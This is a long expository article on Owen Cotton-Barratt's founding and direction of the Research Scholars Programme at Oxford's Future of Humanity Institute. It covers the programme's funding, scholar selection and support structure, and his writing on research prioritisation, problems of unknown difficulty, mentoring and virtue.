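# Owen Cotton-Barratt and the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute

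## Why the programme was created and what Cotton-Barratt did in it

The Research Scholars Programme (RSP) was a two-year salaried programme for early-career researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), part of the University of Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had turned to research on humanity's long-term prospects, founded it in 2018 and directed it. The participants, whom FHI called scholars, spent most of their time on projects they chose themselves. Much of the programme's purpose was to help them learn to choose projects well.

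The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the donor James Martin. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on large questions about human civilisation, and tried to keep ordinary academic pressures away from them. At first he only partly succeeded, because FHI had just three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and they sometimes studied less relevant subjects to pay the bills, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history that Sandberg calls neither unbiased nor complete. Funding grew after Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff. It closed on 16 April 2024.

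FHI researchers studied which present actions matter most for the long-term future, and called this work macrostrategy. Much of it involved looking for "crucial considerations", meaning facts or arguments that radically change how good a course of action looks. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that one has been holding the map upside down. Bostrom gave an example in a 2003 paper, written before FHI existed. Suppose that value adds up across lives, and that the universe's resources could support an enormous number of them. Then every delay in settling space looks like a huge loss, and the obvious conclusion is to hurry. But a civilisation that destroys itself first gets none of that value, so on the same premises, reducing the risk of destruction matters more than speed.

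### From mathematics to FHI

Cotton-Barratt completed a doctorate at Oxford in geometric group theory, a field between algebra and topology, and worked as a research fellow at the University of Southampton, according to the profile *Owen Cotton-Barratt* on the website of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and carry them out. He described his change of career in a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Around the end of his doctorate he began talking to people at FHI and realised that he had been choosing research topics purely because they fascinated him. He could get interested in many things, so he thought he might as well use some of that freedom to choose topics that mattered. He still gave fascination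 some weight, and told Wiblin that a sense of what is boring often steers good researchers away from dead ends before they can explain why.

By September 2016 he held a post at FHI and was director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, listed a recommended grant of $119,670 for a project to identify the work that would most reduce the risk of harm from superintelligent AI, given that such systems were probably many years away. Most of his research was similarly about how to compare actions when nobody knows much about their effects.

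The insurance proposal in the interview's title came from Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, who suggested making laboratories that create dangerous flu viruses insure against the expected damage. A scientist would feel terrible if an accident killed five people, but could not feel 100 million times worse if it killed 500 million, so the scientist's own caution will never match the stakes. The insurer, with far more to lose, would demand proper safety standards. Discussing research talent in the same interview, Cotton-Barratt hoped to "work out how to set up the systems that empower those people". He never says that one idea led to the other, but both would change the arrangements around researchers rather than their intentions.

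### What was in short supply

FHI had enough applicants, but Sandberg recalls that he and his colleagues often found them too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research to other people's. FHI created RSP to address this by bringing promising young researchers into the institute for two years, where they would learn from its conversations and contribute to them. FHI also began funding doctoral students at Oxford in the same year.

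In April 2018, while he was still setting up the programme, Cotton-Barratt gave a different explanation of the problem. He told Wiblin that people generally do not take PhDs in the subjects that FHI studied, so they lack research experience and struggle to get research jobs. He wanted to hire people with or without doctorates, let them use their own judgement about what was important, and give them feedback on that judgement. Timing also mattered, because academic employers often look at how much a person has done since the PhD, so a year spent exploring research topics is a greater disadvantage after the PhD than before it. Someone who explores first can choose a thesis topic that already seems valuable and finish with the right expertise.

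The two accounts are compatible. Doctoral students are rewarded for specialising, so if researchers usually start with a doctorate, an institute that wants generalists will see many specialists. Neither Sandberg nor Cotton-Barratt makes this connection. Cotton-Barratt's account is better evidence of what the founder had in mind, because he gave his reasons before the first scholar arrived, while Sandberg was looking back after six years.

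Two years into the programme, Cotton-Barratt (2020) put the point more sharply in *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), where he took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum. A user named MichaelA described a common complaint in the movement that plenty of people could become good researchers but too few could mentor them, partly because the best mentors also had valuable research of their own to do. Cotton-Barratt broadly agreed, but he thought the shortage was mainly of people who are decent at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities, rather than of researchers. He saw research as a major use for such people, but far from the only one.

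MichaelA asked what the category included, guessing that it covered grant-making and an organisation's overall strategy but not the choice of an accounting firm. MichaelA suggested that Cotton-Barratt might mean people who can tell which strategies and interventions to pursue. Cotton-Barratt replied that this was mostly right, but that there was a grey area. He said that people with the skill keep in mind the reasons for choosing an intervention, and that those reasons affect how they carry it out from day to day.

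This is a wider aim than Sandberg's, which was to address the narrowness of job applicants by producing broader researchers. On Cotton-Barratt's account, a scholar who left research for grant-making could be just as much of a success. FHI's public description is closer to his version. FHI wrote on its *Research Scholars Programme* page that scholars' work need not be macrostrategy research, or research at all, so long as thinking about long-term consequences came first. Their work could include advising governments, writing software or setting up new institutions. However, everyone had to spend some time on research, and FHI told people with no interest in it that the programme would not suit them.

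Cotton-Barratt wrote that RSP dealt with only one facet of the shortage. He was also less inclined than MichaelA to treat the lack of mentors inside the movement as a problem to fix, because he wanted a solid fraction of effective altruists to spend part of their careers outside its organisations. There they could learn from leading experts, build a network and pass on their own ideas. He thought a movement that cut itself off from the rest of intellectual life would be "way worse". Several scholars had come to RSP after an earlier career, and he thought they were getting real benefit from it.

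Another user, Misha Yagudin, listed four time horizons from one of Cotton-Barratt's talks on AI, of roughly 5, 15, 40 and 100 years, and asked which of them RSP served. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was mainly the 40-year one, with the 15-year one a significant second. His remarks in the 2018 interview help explain this, although they concern AI in general. He had argued that if advanced AI were only a few years off, people already in the field would be almost the only ones able to affect it, but that over several decades it matters more to build communities and intellectual habits that let the best ideas rise.

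The lack of mentors also drew Cotton-Barratt away from his own research, a move he called "something of an active decision". His impression was that the time he had previously put into junior researchers had brought good returns, and that there was a significant bottleneck in the research community, but he gave no cases or figures for either. He thought he was suited to the job because he got up to speed quickly on other people's projects, kept the larger purpose in mind, could see where a researcher was stuck, and often worked better when reacting than when initiating. He did not know whether mentoring was his comparative advantage in the long run.

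He also kept doing research. He told MichaelA that it is a little hard to make mentoring more than half of what a person does. In 2020 he published a paper on layered defences against human extinction with Sandberg and Max Daniel, who was then one of the scholars.

### The money

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, backed the programme from the start. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* entry for July 2018 set out awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. One of the largest parts would let FHI hire for an education and training programme under Cotton-Barratt, though Open Philanthropy did not publish the amount. By the entry's last update, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed US$12,250,810, and the remainder depended on successful hiring. Sandberg, who puts the 2018 money at £13.3 million, reports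 that a large part of it stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 grant for the funder, had co-written a 2014 FHI report on technological risks with Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and others. The award is therefore weak evidence of how an outsider would have judged the plan.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry for May 2020 covers two further grants, together worth £1,298,023 ($1,586,224 at the time), for hiring future scholars. A committee set the figure by pooling its members' judgements. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's "early career researcher programs", which may have included its doctoral scholarships. Of all these sums, only the £1,298,023 was clearly for RSP alone.

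### Starting without a written theory

When the first scholars arrived in October 2018, Cotton-Barratt had no written theory of change, meaning an account of how a programme's activities should lead to its intended results. He explained in the 2020 session that he had one in his head, with several ideas about how the programme might produce value. In the early days, much of it was closer to a hunch. He was "pretty sure there's significant value available via something in this vicinity", and thought the way to find it was to try. He shared the parts he could put into words, first in conversations before the launch and then in presentations to the scholars, and returned to them periodically. As colleagues gained a larger stake in the programme, they formed their own unwritten theories, and the group set aside some time to compare them.

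He thought that writing the theory down would help people agree on direction and priorities, and would give critics something specific to respond to, so mistakes would be found sooner. But he also thought that a person's best attempt at stating an idea may be dumber than the idea itself, in which case it can be wiser to follow the unstated version. He called this a distant relative of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. And if the director is going to follow the unstated version anyway, giving colleagues the written one may mislead them about how he makes decisions. He favoured a lot of explicit discussion, ideally without a commitment to reach an answer.

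This argument works better for one person than for a group. Cotton-Barratt could consult his own internal sense of the programme, but a manager or a scholar could not, and by his own account there were several unwritten theories by 2020. He partly conceded the point, writing that the drawbacks of explicitness were "quite emotionally resonant" for him and might pull him too far towards leaving things unsaid. He had appreciated it when people pushed him to lay out his best guesses. He also expected that it would make more sense to settle on a theory and share it as the programme matured and there was less left to discover about what worked.

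Cotton-Barratt thought FHI as a whole was even less explicit. He suggested, as speculation, that Bostrom disliked the same drawbacks, perhaps more strongly. Sandberg's history supports the claim that FHI was inexplicit, but doesn't confirm the guess about Bostrom's reasons. Sandberg writes that FHI gave plans and structure minimal weight, which sometimes backfired, and he thinks the institute somewhat failed to reorganise itself as it grew.

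### The director and the managers

Other people handled much of the programme's daily running. When the Future of Humanity Institute advertised for a project coordinator in the summer of 2019, it described a programme of nine scholars with Cotton-Barratt as director and Rose Hadshar as project manager. A second intake and FHI's first doctoral scholars, due that September, would more than double the number of junior researchers in RSP's care. The coordinator would take on scheduling, financial processes, research retreats and the doctoral scholarships, and lead some side projects, such as trying out a two-week training workshop.

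Before managing the programme, Hadshar organised an effective altruism conference and then did a run of "random jobs" in consulting, policy research and translation, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Rose Hadshar*. As manager, Hadshar liked helping people directly but disliked the pressure and the difficulty of getting good feedback on the work. In August 2020, as applications opened for a third cohort, Hadshar presented the programme to possible applicants in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020), a collection of scholars' own descriptions of it.

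Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this division of work in September 2020. He wrote that parts of running RSP were not his strength and that he was lucky to have project managers who had "taken ownership" of much of it. He did not name them, but Hadshar is surely one. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* records that Max Daniel, his co-author on the extinction paper, was only then moving from scholar to manager, so Daniel can hardly be due the credit for the first two years. Cotton-Barratt regarded the mentoring and the sense of direction as his own contribution.

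Some of these working relationships outlasted FHI. Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page lists him as a research consultant, and his 2026 articles there include several with Hadshar and one with Lukas Finnveden, a former scholar.

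## Choosing scholars and choosing projects

FHI selected scholars through a written application, a trial task and an interview. According to its programme page, applicants in the 2020 round first chose between two posts. A research scholar would typically have, or be about to finish, a first degree in a technical subject. A senior research scholar would have a doctorate, or a master's degree and further research experience. The work was much the same in both posts, and applicants who were unsure could apply for both.

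The written application included a CV, a covering letter, the names of two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The statement began with about 250 words of concrete questions the applicant was curious about, ideally ones with definite answers that they could imagine learning within months or years. Another 250 words or so listed ideas for projects, in research or otherwise, that might be valuable for the world. Applicants then sketched two possible projects in about 350 words each, explaining why each would be valuable, how they would go about it and what worried them most about it.

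FHI did not say what each part of the statement was meant to test, but it is fairly clear from the instructions. The questions show whether an applicant is curious and can turn that curiosity into something answerable. The list of projects would be hard for someone who had fascinating questions but no idea what the answers would be good for. The sketches test whether an applicant can defend a choice, plan the work and see what is wrong with the plan. In his 2018 interview, Cotton-Barratt had recommended mixing fascination with importance when choosing research. The first part of the statement covers fascination and the second covers importance, though he never gave this as the reason for the design.

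The sketches did not have to be polished, and FHI preferred two that differed from each other. It expected some successful applicants to pursue their proposals and others to work in different areas, so it was judging how applicants reasoned about projects more than choosing projects to fund.

Applications closed in mid-September 2020. FHI planned to notify longlisted applicants that same week, contact their references, receive their trial tasks by 28 September, and hold interviews between 6 and 8 October.

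FHI asked applicants to address three selection criteria in the covering letter:

- Being sharp and curious. Reading papers from many disciplines for fun was a good sign, and so was diving into fields that seemed confusing or wrong.
- Paying attention to scope and long-term impact, which included a habit of thinking in numbers.
- Being engaged and proactive. FHI wanted people who would try things rather than freeze when they had too many options, and who would fix problems they noticed in a young programme.

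A forum user, jacobpfau, asked which avoidable mistakes had led to otherwise qualified applicants being rejected, and later posted Hadshar's private answer with permission. Some applicants had described the value of their research ideas too narrowly, without discussing the long term. Others had seemed overconfident because they neglected likely obstacles and uncertainty, so treating the question about worries as a formality could lose an applicant a place.

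### Who got in

Nine people started in the first round, from about 150 applications, and ten in the second, from about 250. FHI planned to take eight in the third. Hadshar gave these figures in August 2020, and they imply acceptance rates of about 6% and 4% for the first two rounds. Cotton-Barratt added that a few other applicants had declined offers, so the real rates were a little higher. FHI's summer research fellowship, a much shorter commitment, took 27 people from about 300 applications.

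Another user asked how many scholars had come from cold applications. Cotton-Barratt answered from memory that just under half had been unknown to everyone on the selection committee before they applied, and that about half of the rest had spoken with him once. If he meant all 19 scholars from the first two rounds, that is roughly nine strangers, five slight acquaintances and five people he knew better.

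Max Daniel, from the first cohort, was in the last group. Daniel had spoken to Cotton-Barratt three to five times since 2017 and had once applied to an organisation run by another member of the committee. But Daniel, who had worked for an effective altruist organisation in Berlin since 2016, knew none of the other eight scholars even moderately well and had never heard of four of them. Daniel thought the movement too insular and was pleasantly surprised by this.

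These recollections show that an outsider could get in, but not that outsiders had the same chance as everyone else. That depends on how many of the 400 or so applicants the committee already knew. If it knew only a few dozen, people with a connection did far better than strangers. Even then, the reason might not be favouritism, since Cotton-Barratt may have talked to promising people and encouraged them to apply.

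### Whom the programme suited

FHI thought RSP would suit people who had lots of ideas but did not know which to pursue, or whose interests crossed several research areas. It also thought the programme would suit people who needed time before committing to a doctoral or postdoctoral topic, or who wanted to find out whether they were better suited to research or to related work. FHI had a soft preference for applicants with a technical degree, but social scientists, historians and philosophers could apply. Scholars did not have to specialise. Hadshar told a prospective applicant with a policy background that most scholars leaned towards academic work, but that a few were doing policy work with a fair bit of success.

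FHI was also frank about who should go elsewhere. Someone who already knew what they wanted to work on in the long run, especially outside FHI's fields, might do better to start straight away among experts, for instance in a PhD. The programme was also a poor fit for people who wanted detailed management and did not thrive when directing themselves. This was sensible advice, since even scholars who had chosen the programme for its freedom sometimes struggled to settle on a direction.

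### Exploring before a PhD

Cotton-Barratt had reasons for exploring early besides the timing of academic careers. In the 2018 interview, which Wiblin and Harris published, he worried about young academics who feel they are not entitled to an opinion about which research matters until they have tenure. He thought that choosing important questions is a skill, and that people who put it off get no practice. They also spend years building expertise that is only close to what they care about. Because real-world feedback on the choice of questions is slow and messy, he suggested also asking thinkers whose judgement one trusts.

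He recommended spending at least 10 or 20% of one's attention on working out what is valuable and experimenting with it. He thought people early in their careers should also put at least 20% into setting those careers up to go well. His own recent split was about 90% on work he thought valuable and 10% on turning it into papers, but he did not think that split was right for everyone.

Cotton-Barratt was not arguing against doctorates. He said that academia teaches people how to write good papers, and that they might as well learn this on a topic that matters. He expected that talented students who arrived with their own topic would quite often find a willing supervisor.

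He accepted that some people who followed this advice would miss out on academic careers. He thought this loss was tolerable because a few star researchers have much of the impact, and they would probably succeed on any topic if they put enough work into respectable papers. He offered no evidence that they would. His argument is also about the total good that research does, so it is little comfort to a 23-year-old who cannot tell whether they will be a star.

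The drawback is likely to vary by field. In the 2020 question session, Ben West said he had hesitated to recommend RSP to life scientists considering a PhD, because credentials seemed to matter more in biotechnology than in FHI's other areas. Cotton-Barratt said he was no expert on biosecurity careers but agreed that this was a reason against RSP, though not an overwhelming one. He said a scholar could still do a PhD afterwards, on a topic closer to what they eventually cared about, or come to RSP with a PhD already, and that some jobs might depend less on credentials. Gregory Lewis agreed, and added that some people had pursued higher degrees while on the programme. FHI wrote on its own page only that this might be possible in unusual circumstances.

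These replies address the worry for someone who will get a doctorate anyway, but a life scientist who might do RSP instead of a PhD has more reason to hesitate.

### Prospecting for gold

Once accepted, scholars had to decide what to work on. Cotton-Barratt had been writing about that kind of decision for years, though FHI's programme page does not mention this work. In the 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt used gold as a metaphor for whatever one values and asked how to find the places with the most of it.

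He started from the premise that opportunities to do good have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases hold much of the total. Measuring five people gives a decent estimate of average height, but digging in five random places gives a poor estimate of how much gold there is in the world. He cited estimates for health programmes in developing countries, in which the most cost-effective group did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the least. If most of the value lies in the top 1%, learning that a project is at the 90th percentile can be bad news, because it rules out the top 1%. He also concluded that trying a lot of things and seeing which works best is not enough, because nobody can try enough of them or measure the results well enough.

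He then broke the value of work into the area, the particular intervention and the team, and multiplied the three. A great team in an unimportant area achieves little, and so does a poor team in an important one. To compare areas, he split the value of a little extra work into three further factors:

value of extra work = scale × tractability × uncrowdedness

Scale is the value of solving one more per cent of the problem. Tractability is how much more of the problem gets solved for a given percentage increase in work, and uncrowdedness is one divided by the total work so far. Multiplying the three terms cancels everything except the value of the extra work, so the equation is true by construction. It is useful only if the three terms are easier to estimate than that value is directly. Cotton-Barratt thought they were, mainly because people already used a looser version and seemed to find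 it helpful.

A very low score on any factor rules out a project. Cotton-Barratt would not spend an hour helping a bee, however easy and neglected the task, and he would not work on perpetual motion machines. Crowding matters because people tend to do the easy work first. The first book on superintelligence mattered more than the 101st would. He therefore distinguished how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good the next person can do. Climate change might rank near the top on the first question and much lower on the second, which is usually the one that matters to an individual choosing a project.

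A person's own abilities matter too. In Cotton-Barratt's Harry Potter example, Hermione is the best of three friends at research, potions and wand work. She should do the research, because nobody else is good at it and Harry is passable at potions. Similarly, a mediocre technical researcher who communicates well might do more good by helping better researchers explain their work.

Cotton-Barratt ended by saying he was confident that the distribution of opportunities starts out heavy-tailed, but not about how extreme it is. If enough people look for the best opportunities and take them, the distribution of those left may be much more even. He also knew some smart people who thought he overstated diminishing returns.

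### Problems of unknown difficulty

Tractability is hard to estimate in research, because often nobody knows how much work a question will take. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) introduced a series of essays on the subject that he wrote for the Global Priorities Project. He wanted to know how much society should spend on areas such as fusion or medical research, and how a donor could compare research with more direct ways of helping.

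*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* sets out Cotton-Barratt's basic model. He supposed that each problem has a difficulty, D, and is solved only when people have put in D units of effort, with no partial solution before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this uncertainty, he suggested that no tenfold range, from X to 10X, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

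On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the effort by the same amount, such a belief will usually be a broad, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaced the hump with a flat box. Call the ends of the box a and b, and let p be the probability that D lies between them. Because the box is flat, every doubling of effort inside it has the same chance of solving the problem. By the time total effort reaches x, the chance of success is

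p × ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem is the slope of this curve, which is about

p / (x ln(b/a))

He used "logarithmic returns" to mean that the value of the next unit of effort is inversely proportional to the effort already put in.

That is the chance before any work starts. If people have already put in x units and failed, they know that D is greater than x. Dividing that chance by the probability that the problem would still be unsolved, which is one minus the first expression, accounts for this.

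Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a problem has a 50% chance of taking between 10 and 1,000 person-years and a 50% chance of taking more. Then p is 0.5 and ln(b/a) is ln(100), or about 4.6. Each doubling of effort within that range adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 10 to 20 person-years or from 500 to 1,000.

| Person-years so far | Chance of success by then | Chance for the next person-year, judged at the start | Chance for the next person-year, given failure so far |
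|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5% | 0.54% | 0.59% |
| 200 | 33% | 0.054% | 0.08% |

Judged at the start, the next person-year of work is ten times as likely to solve the problem after 20 person-years as after 200. Once we account for the failure of the earlier work, it is about seven times as likely. A researcher choosing between two such problems, one at each stage, should therefore choose the one with 200 person-years behind it only if solving it would be worth more than about seven times as much.

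The first essay assumed that success was certain by the end of the box. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) allowed for a lower probability. It treated an earlier solution as the main benefit of extra research, since others will probably solve the problem eventually anyway. After several simplifications, Cotton-Barratt valued an extra dollar at the annual benefit of a solution, divided by current annual spending, multiplied by p / ln(y/z), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y.

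He tried it on nuclear fusion, with guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. The answer was about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He took this as a sign that the world might be spending too little on fusion and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large change in the guess about difficulty has a fairly small effect on the answer. If the 50% chance required a ten-thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one, the answer would fall only from $22 to $11. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale and crowding, provided that the problem is soluble and might turn out to be easy. This is useful because difficulty is the factor people know least about.

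He also argued that whole fields tend to show logarithmic returns. If a field has similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, harder problems are not generally more valuable, and researchers solve the easiest first, then problems that are ten times as hard take ten times as much work to solve and bring the same total benefit. Cotton-Barratt found a roughly similar pattern if researchers always choose the best value for effort, and even if they know nothing and work on everything at once. In one spreadsheet model of that last case, with 100 problems, the value of extra work fell by a factor of only 1.4 as total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, compared with the factor of two expected under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

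The argument about fields holds only if no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. This can be consistent with the heavy tails in *Prospecting for Gold*, because value for effort can vary enormously even when the benefits do not. For example, two discoveries can be equally valuable while one takes a thousand times as much work.

### When the model fails

The flat box works badly when people know something definite about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a project that combines an unknown puzzle with 1,000 units of routine work. The project takes at least 1,000 units, and the chance of success may be concentrated just above that point. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. The model is unnecessary for jobs that repeat a known task, such as proofreading a long book, because people can estimate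 them from experience.

The formula doesn't suit some problems. A perpetual motion machine has a p close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible one day, but early work has almost no chance of succeeding, so the formula would greatly overstate what the next year of effort could do. For whole fields, the approximation is least reliable near the beginning and the end.

Cotton-Barratt meant the model as a starting point for people who would otherwise have no numbers at all, but by 2020 he had doubts about how much it had achieved. When a user asked for his most valuable research, he listed the work on logarithmic returns as one candidate. It had helped him and some other people think about priorities, but it had not really produced the kind of value he had expected. The logarithm was such an obvious choice of curve, he wrote, that "maybe it didn't really add much". He also listed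 *Prospecting for Gold* and a piece about the growth of movements. Quite a few people had told him that they got something out of one or both, though he found it extremely hard to say what difference either had made.

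## Supporting scholars while leaving them free

The Future of Humanity Institute expected scholars to divide their time between research, learning, applied work (such as organising workshops) and "meta", which meant planning and reflecting on their own work, habits and career. Scholars largely chose the balance themselves. Their research could involve puzzling through a confusion or writing a good summary of an important subject that lacked one, and it did not have to end in a paper. To learn, they could work through a textbook or go to Oxford lectures, which Cotton-Barratt said were generally open to any member of the university, though without academic credit.

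FHI put a fairly light structure around these choices. It went on changing this structure in consultation with scholars, and by 2021 these were the main parts:

| Support | When | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Project cycles | Four a year, six weeks each, optional | One self-contained research project under a supervisor |
| Major project | Three to six months in the second year | Time to produce something substantial and useful |
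| Personal advisor | Every fortnight | Discussion of plans, feedback and support |
| Advisory board | Every quarter | A review of the scholar's work by people the scholar had chosen |
| Work-in-progress seminars | Every fortnight | A chance to discuss unfinished work with other scholars |
| Programme check-ins | Every week | Time to catch up and share news |

A project cycle gave the scholar a deadline and someone to answer to. A scholar who took all four cycles in a year would spend 24 weeks, a little under half the year, on supervised projects. Even eight cycles over two years would test only eight ideas, so the choice of ideas still mattered a great deal, and advisors and boards could help with it. The major project came later, when scholars had had time to explore.

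A forum user asked what help scholars got if they struggled with the freedom, for example over choosing a topic or a method. Hadshar listed project cycles, the major project and quarterly reviews. Scholars could also talk to Cotton-Barratt, the project managers or one another, and FHI offered coaching and other outside support. So FHI knew about the difficulty by August 2020, when its first scholars were near the end of their two years.

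Scholars could also act as mentors. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* page, each summer fellow led a six-week project with support from a more experienced researcher on RSP, and usually produced a research article or something similar. This gave scholars practice at judging someone else's project. FHI did not open the fellowship to applicants in 2021.

FHI also paid for research visits and ran occasional retreats. In normal times it expected scholars to be in the office an average of three days a week, and they organised their own reading groups, salons and workshops. FHI thought scholars would need less structure as the programme went on, and was usually happy for them to make long visits to collaborators elsewhere or to leave early for another opportunity. It expected more of the programme's value to come from this environment than from the formal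 structure.

### Mentoring

In its 2019 job advert, the Future of Humanity Institute said RSP gave scholars mentorship to develop their judgement about what to work on. In the 2020 question session, Cotton-Barratt wrote that mentoring and management were "more like a thousand small things than two big things". He concluded that people would often learn more from several strong mentors than from one, because each would be good at different parts of the job. RSP's structure fits this view, since a scholar could have an advisor, a board and a different supervisor for each project, though he did not say that the structure came from it.

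He thought that some of the most important skills in research mentoring involved passing on intuitions about what is important to work on. He expected these skills to be hard to learn properly outside effective altruism, although people could learn complementary ones elsewhere. This is in slight tension with the aim of developing scholars' own judgement, because a scholar may simply adopt the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. Having several mentors gives some protection if they do not all share the same assumptions.

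MichaelA asked how people could build the skills for this kind of work. Cotton-Barratt suggested reading a lot of research and forming views about which pieces are valuable, looking for flaws in good work and merits in bad work. He also advised people to help others generously with their projects and to check afterwards whether the help had been useful, while making it safe to say no. This would take some care at RSP, where a scholar might not want to tell the director that his advice hadn't helped. He thought mentors should also try research themselves, to learn first-hand what is difficult about it. He expected the demand for mentoring skills to remain fairly high for at least a decade.

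Another user, John Maxwell, wondered why people who needed mentoring did not just work as assistants to the researchers who could provide it, much as graduate students do for professors. MichaelA asked for Cotton-Barratt's opinion, but Cotton-Barratt didn't reply. An assistant gives the mentor useful labour in return for their time, but works on a question that someone else has chosen, and RSP was mainly meant to develop the skill of choosing questions.

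### Academic norms and the programme's culture

Cotton-Barratt guessed that between 10% and 30% of effective altruism's intellectual work went through the standard academic process, and he had mixed feelings about the rest going elsewhere. He saw academia as largely a competition to polish ideas and present them in the best light. This makes researchers care about credit and hesitate to share early ideas in case someone else publishes first. But it also pushes them to investigate an idea thoroughly and find the clearest way to explain it, which saves later readers time. He wanted researchers, inside or outside academia, to be more thorough and clear, less concerned with credit, and more willing to share early ideas.

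He thought the credentials that come with academic work had some value too, but that people would notice really high-quality work wherever someone did it. This is more plausible for an established researcher than for a beginner, whose work fewer people will read.

Sandberg recalls that FHI as a whole valued insight, intellectual honesty and interest in other disciplines, and played down credentials and "the normal academic game". RSP's fortnightly seminars gave scholars somewhere to show unfinished ideas, and the major project put some pressure on them to finish and polish one. In that sense the programme had a version of both things Cotton-Barratt wanted, though he did not describe it that way.

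The Future of Humanity Institute said it wanted people at RSP to disagree openly and with curiosity, and to aim for excellence while being kind to themselves and to anyone having difficulties. It also wanted them to have enough self-awareness and "shared ownership" to correct the culture when it drifted from these aims. In practice, shared ownership meant that scholars could set up their own activities and adjust existing ones in conversation with the managers. This was sensible in a young programme, since scholars would often be the first to notice when something was not working.

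### How people should be

MichaelA also asked Cotton-Barratt what he believed that most people at FHI, or most effective altruists, would disagree with. He answered that people trying to build a community should think about how people should be, such as which virtues to cultivate and celebrate, and that this was more important than thinking only about what they should do. He called this his own impression, before adjusting for what others thought. He had drafts on the subject and hoped to publish something within a few months.

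His research note on a "web of virtue" followed four months later, on 1 January 2021, according to a list of forum posts on *virtue ethics*. In it he supposed that the long-term future depends heavily on a few critical moments that people usually cannot identify in advance. If so, the best available predictor of a good outcome may be whether the people and institutions involved have virtues such as foresight, integrity and a willingness to cooperate. Most people will never be involved in one of these moments, but they can cultivate the virtues in themselves and encourage them in others who might be. He was tentative about which virtues mattered most.

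Cotton-Barratt put other posts from this period into a series titled *Everyday Longermism* (the missing "t" is in the original). Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In the series, he asked what this view recommends in ordinary situations, where nobody can trace the effects of a choice over centuries. His provisional answer was to improve decision-making wherever one can, especially for important decisions, while following commonsense morality. One of his invented examples, Elmo, hosts dinner parties where he is curious about his guests' opinions and pushes back "warmly but robustly" when they do not make sense to him. Another, Clara, manages a technology team and encourages people to do things properly rather than chase short-term results.

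Cotton-Barratt gave three reasons for keeping commonsense morality:

- Societies have, in effect, tested it over a long time, and the habits that serve them well probably overlap with those that would serve future societies. He marked this argument as speculative.
- It guards against a naive kind of calculation that overlooks indirect harm. Someone who becomes more strategic without becoming more virtuous may do more damage, because they move into work where their actions have larger effects.
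- It is cheap for people with good intentions and expensive for selfish ones, so it is a credible sign of good faith.

One commenter worried that people might feel they had done their share after a few small everyday acts, and neglect more valuable ones such as giving to effective charities. Cotton-Barratt replied that everyday practice was partly a way to learn longtermist judgement, and that its advocates should be open about which actions matter more. Another doubted that "good decision-making" was a safe goal, because people who learn a little of it may become overconfident. This commenter thought a narrower goal, such as abolishing factory farming, would be harder to get wrong.

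There is a clear parallel with RSP, where FHI could hardly give scholars a list of the right projects and so tried to develop their judgement and character instead. The documented evidence of a connection is much weaker. Cotton-Barratt named Hadshar as one of seven people whose comments on *Everyday Longtermism* were particularly helpful, and he made his remark about virtue while answering questions as RSP's director. Neither fact shows that his ideas about virtue shaped the programme, or that running it led him to them.

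### What scholars gained

The most direct evidence of how scholars experienced all this is Hadshar's 2020 collection of their answers. About 11 of the 19 scholars contributed. Hadshar left out some questions that had few responses or seemed unlikely to help readers, lightly edited some answers, and warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative. The answers are anonymous, so similar remarks could come from one person. The praise is somewhat less reliable because Hadshar was writing for possible applicants, but the criticism is fairly credible because a recruiter would have an obvious reason to leave it out.

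Scholars were most enthusiastic about the freedom. One liked being personally committed to every project they spent time on. Another doubted that any other job would have let them spend so much time on their own research into the future of civilisation. Scholars also valued the company, mentioning lunch conversations, new project ideas and friendships. One said they had met a dozen of their favourite people through RSP.

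Several scholars wrote about personal growth. The organisers had supported them in taking time to improve their health, practise research skills and try mentoring. One scholar found their advisory board really useful for this, and for choosing projects and planning further ahead. Another was surprised by how honest people were about their motives and mental states, which they had never seen in the corporate world. This is some evidence that the culture FHI described existed.

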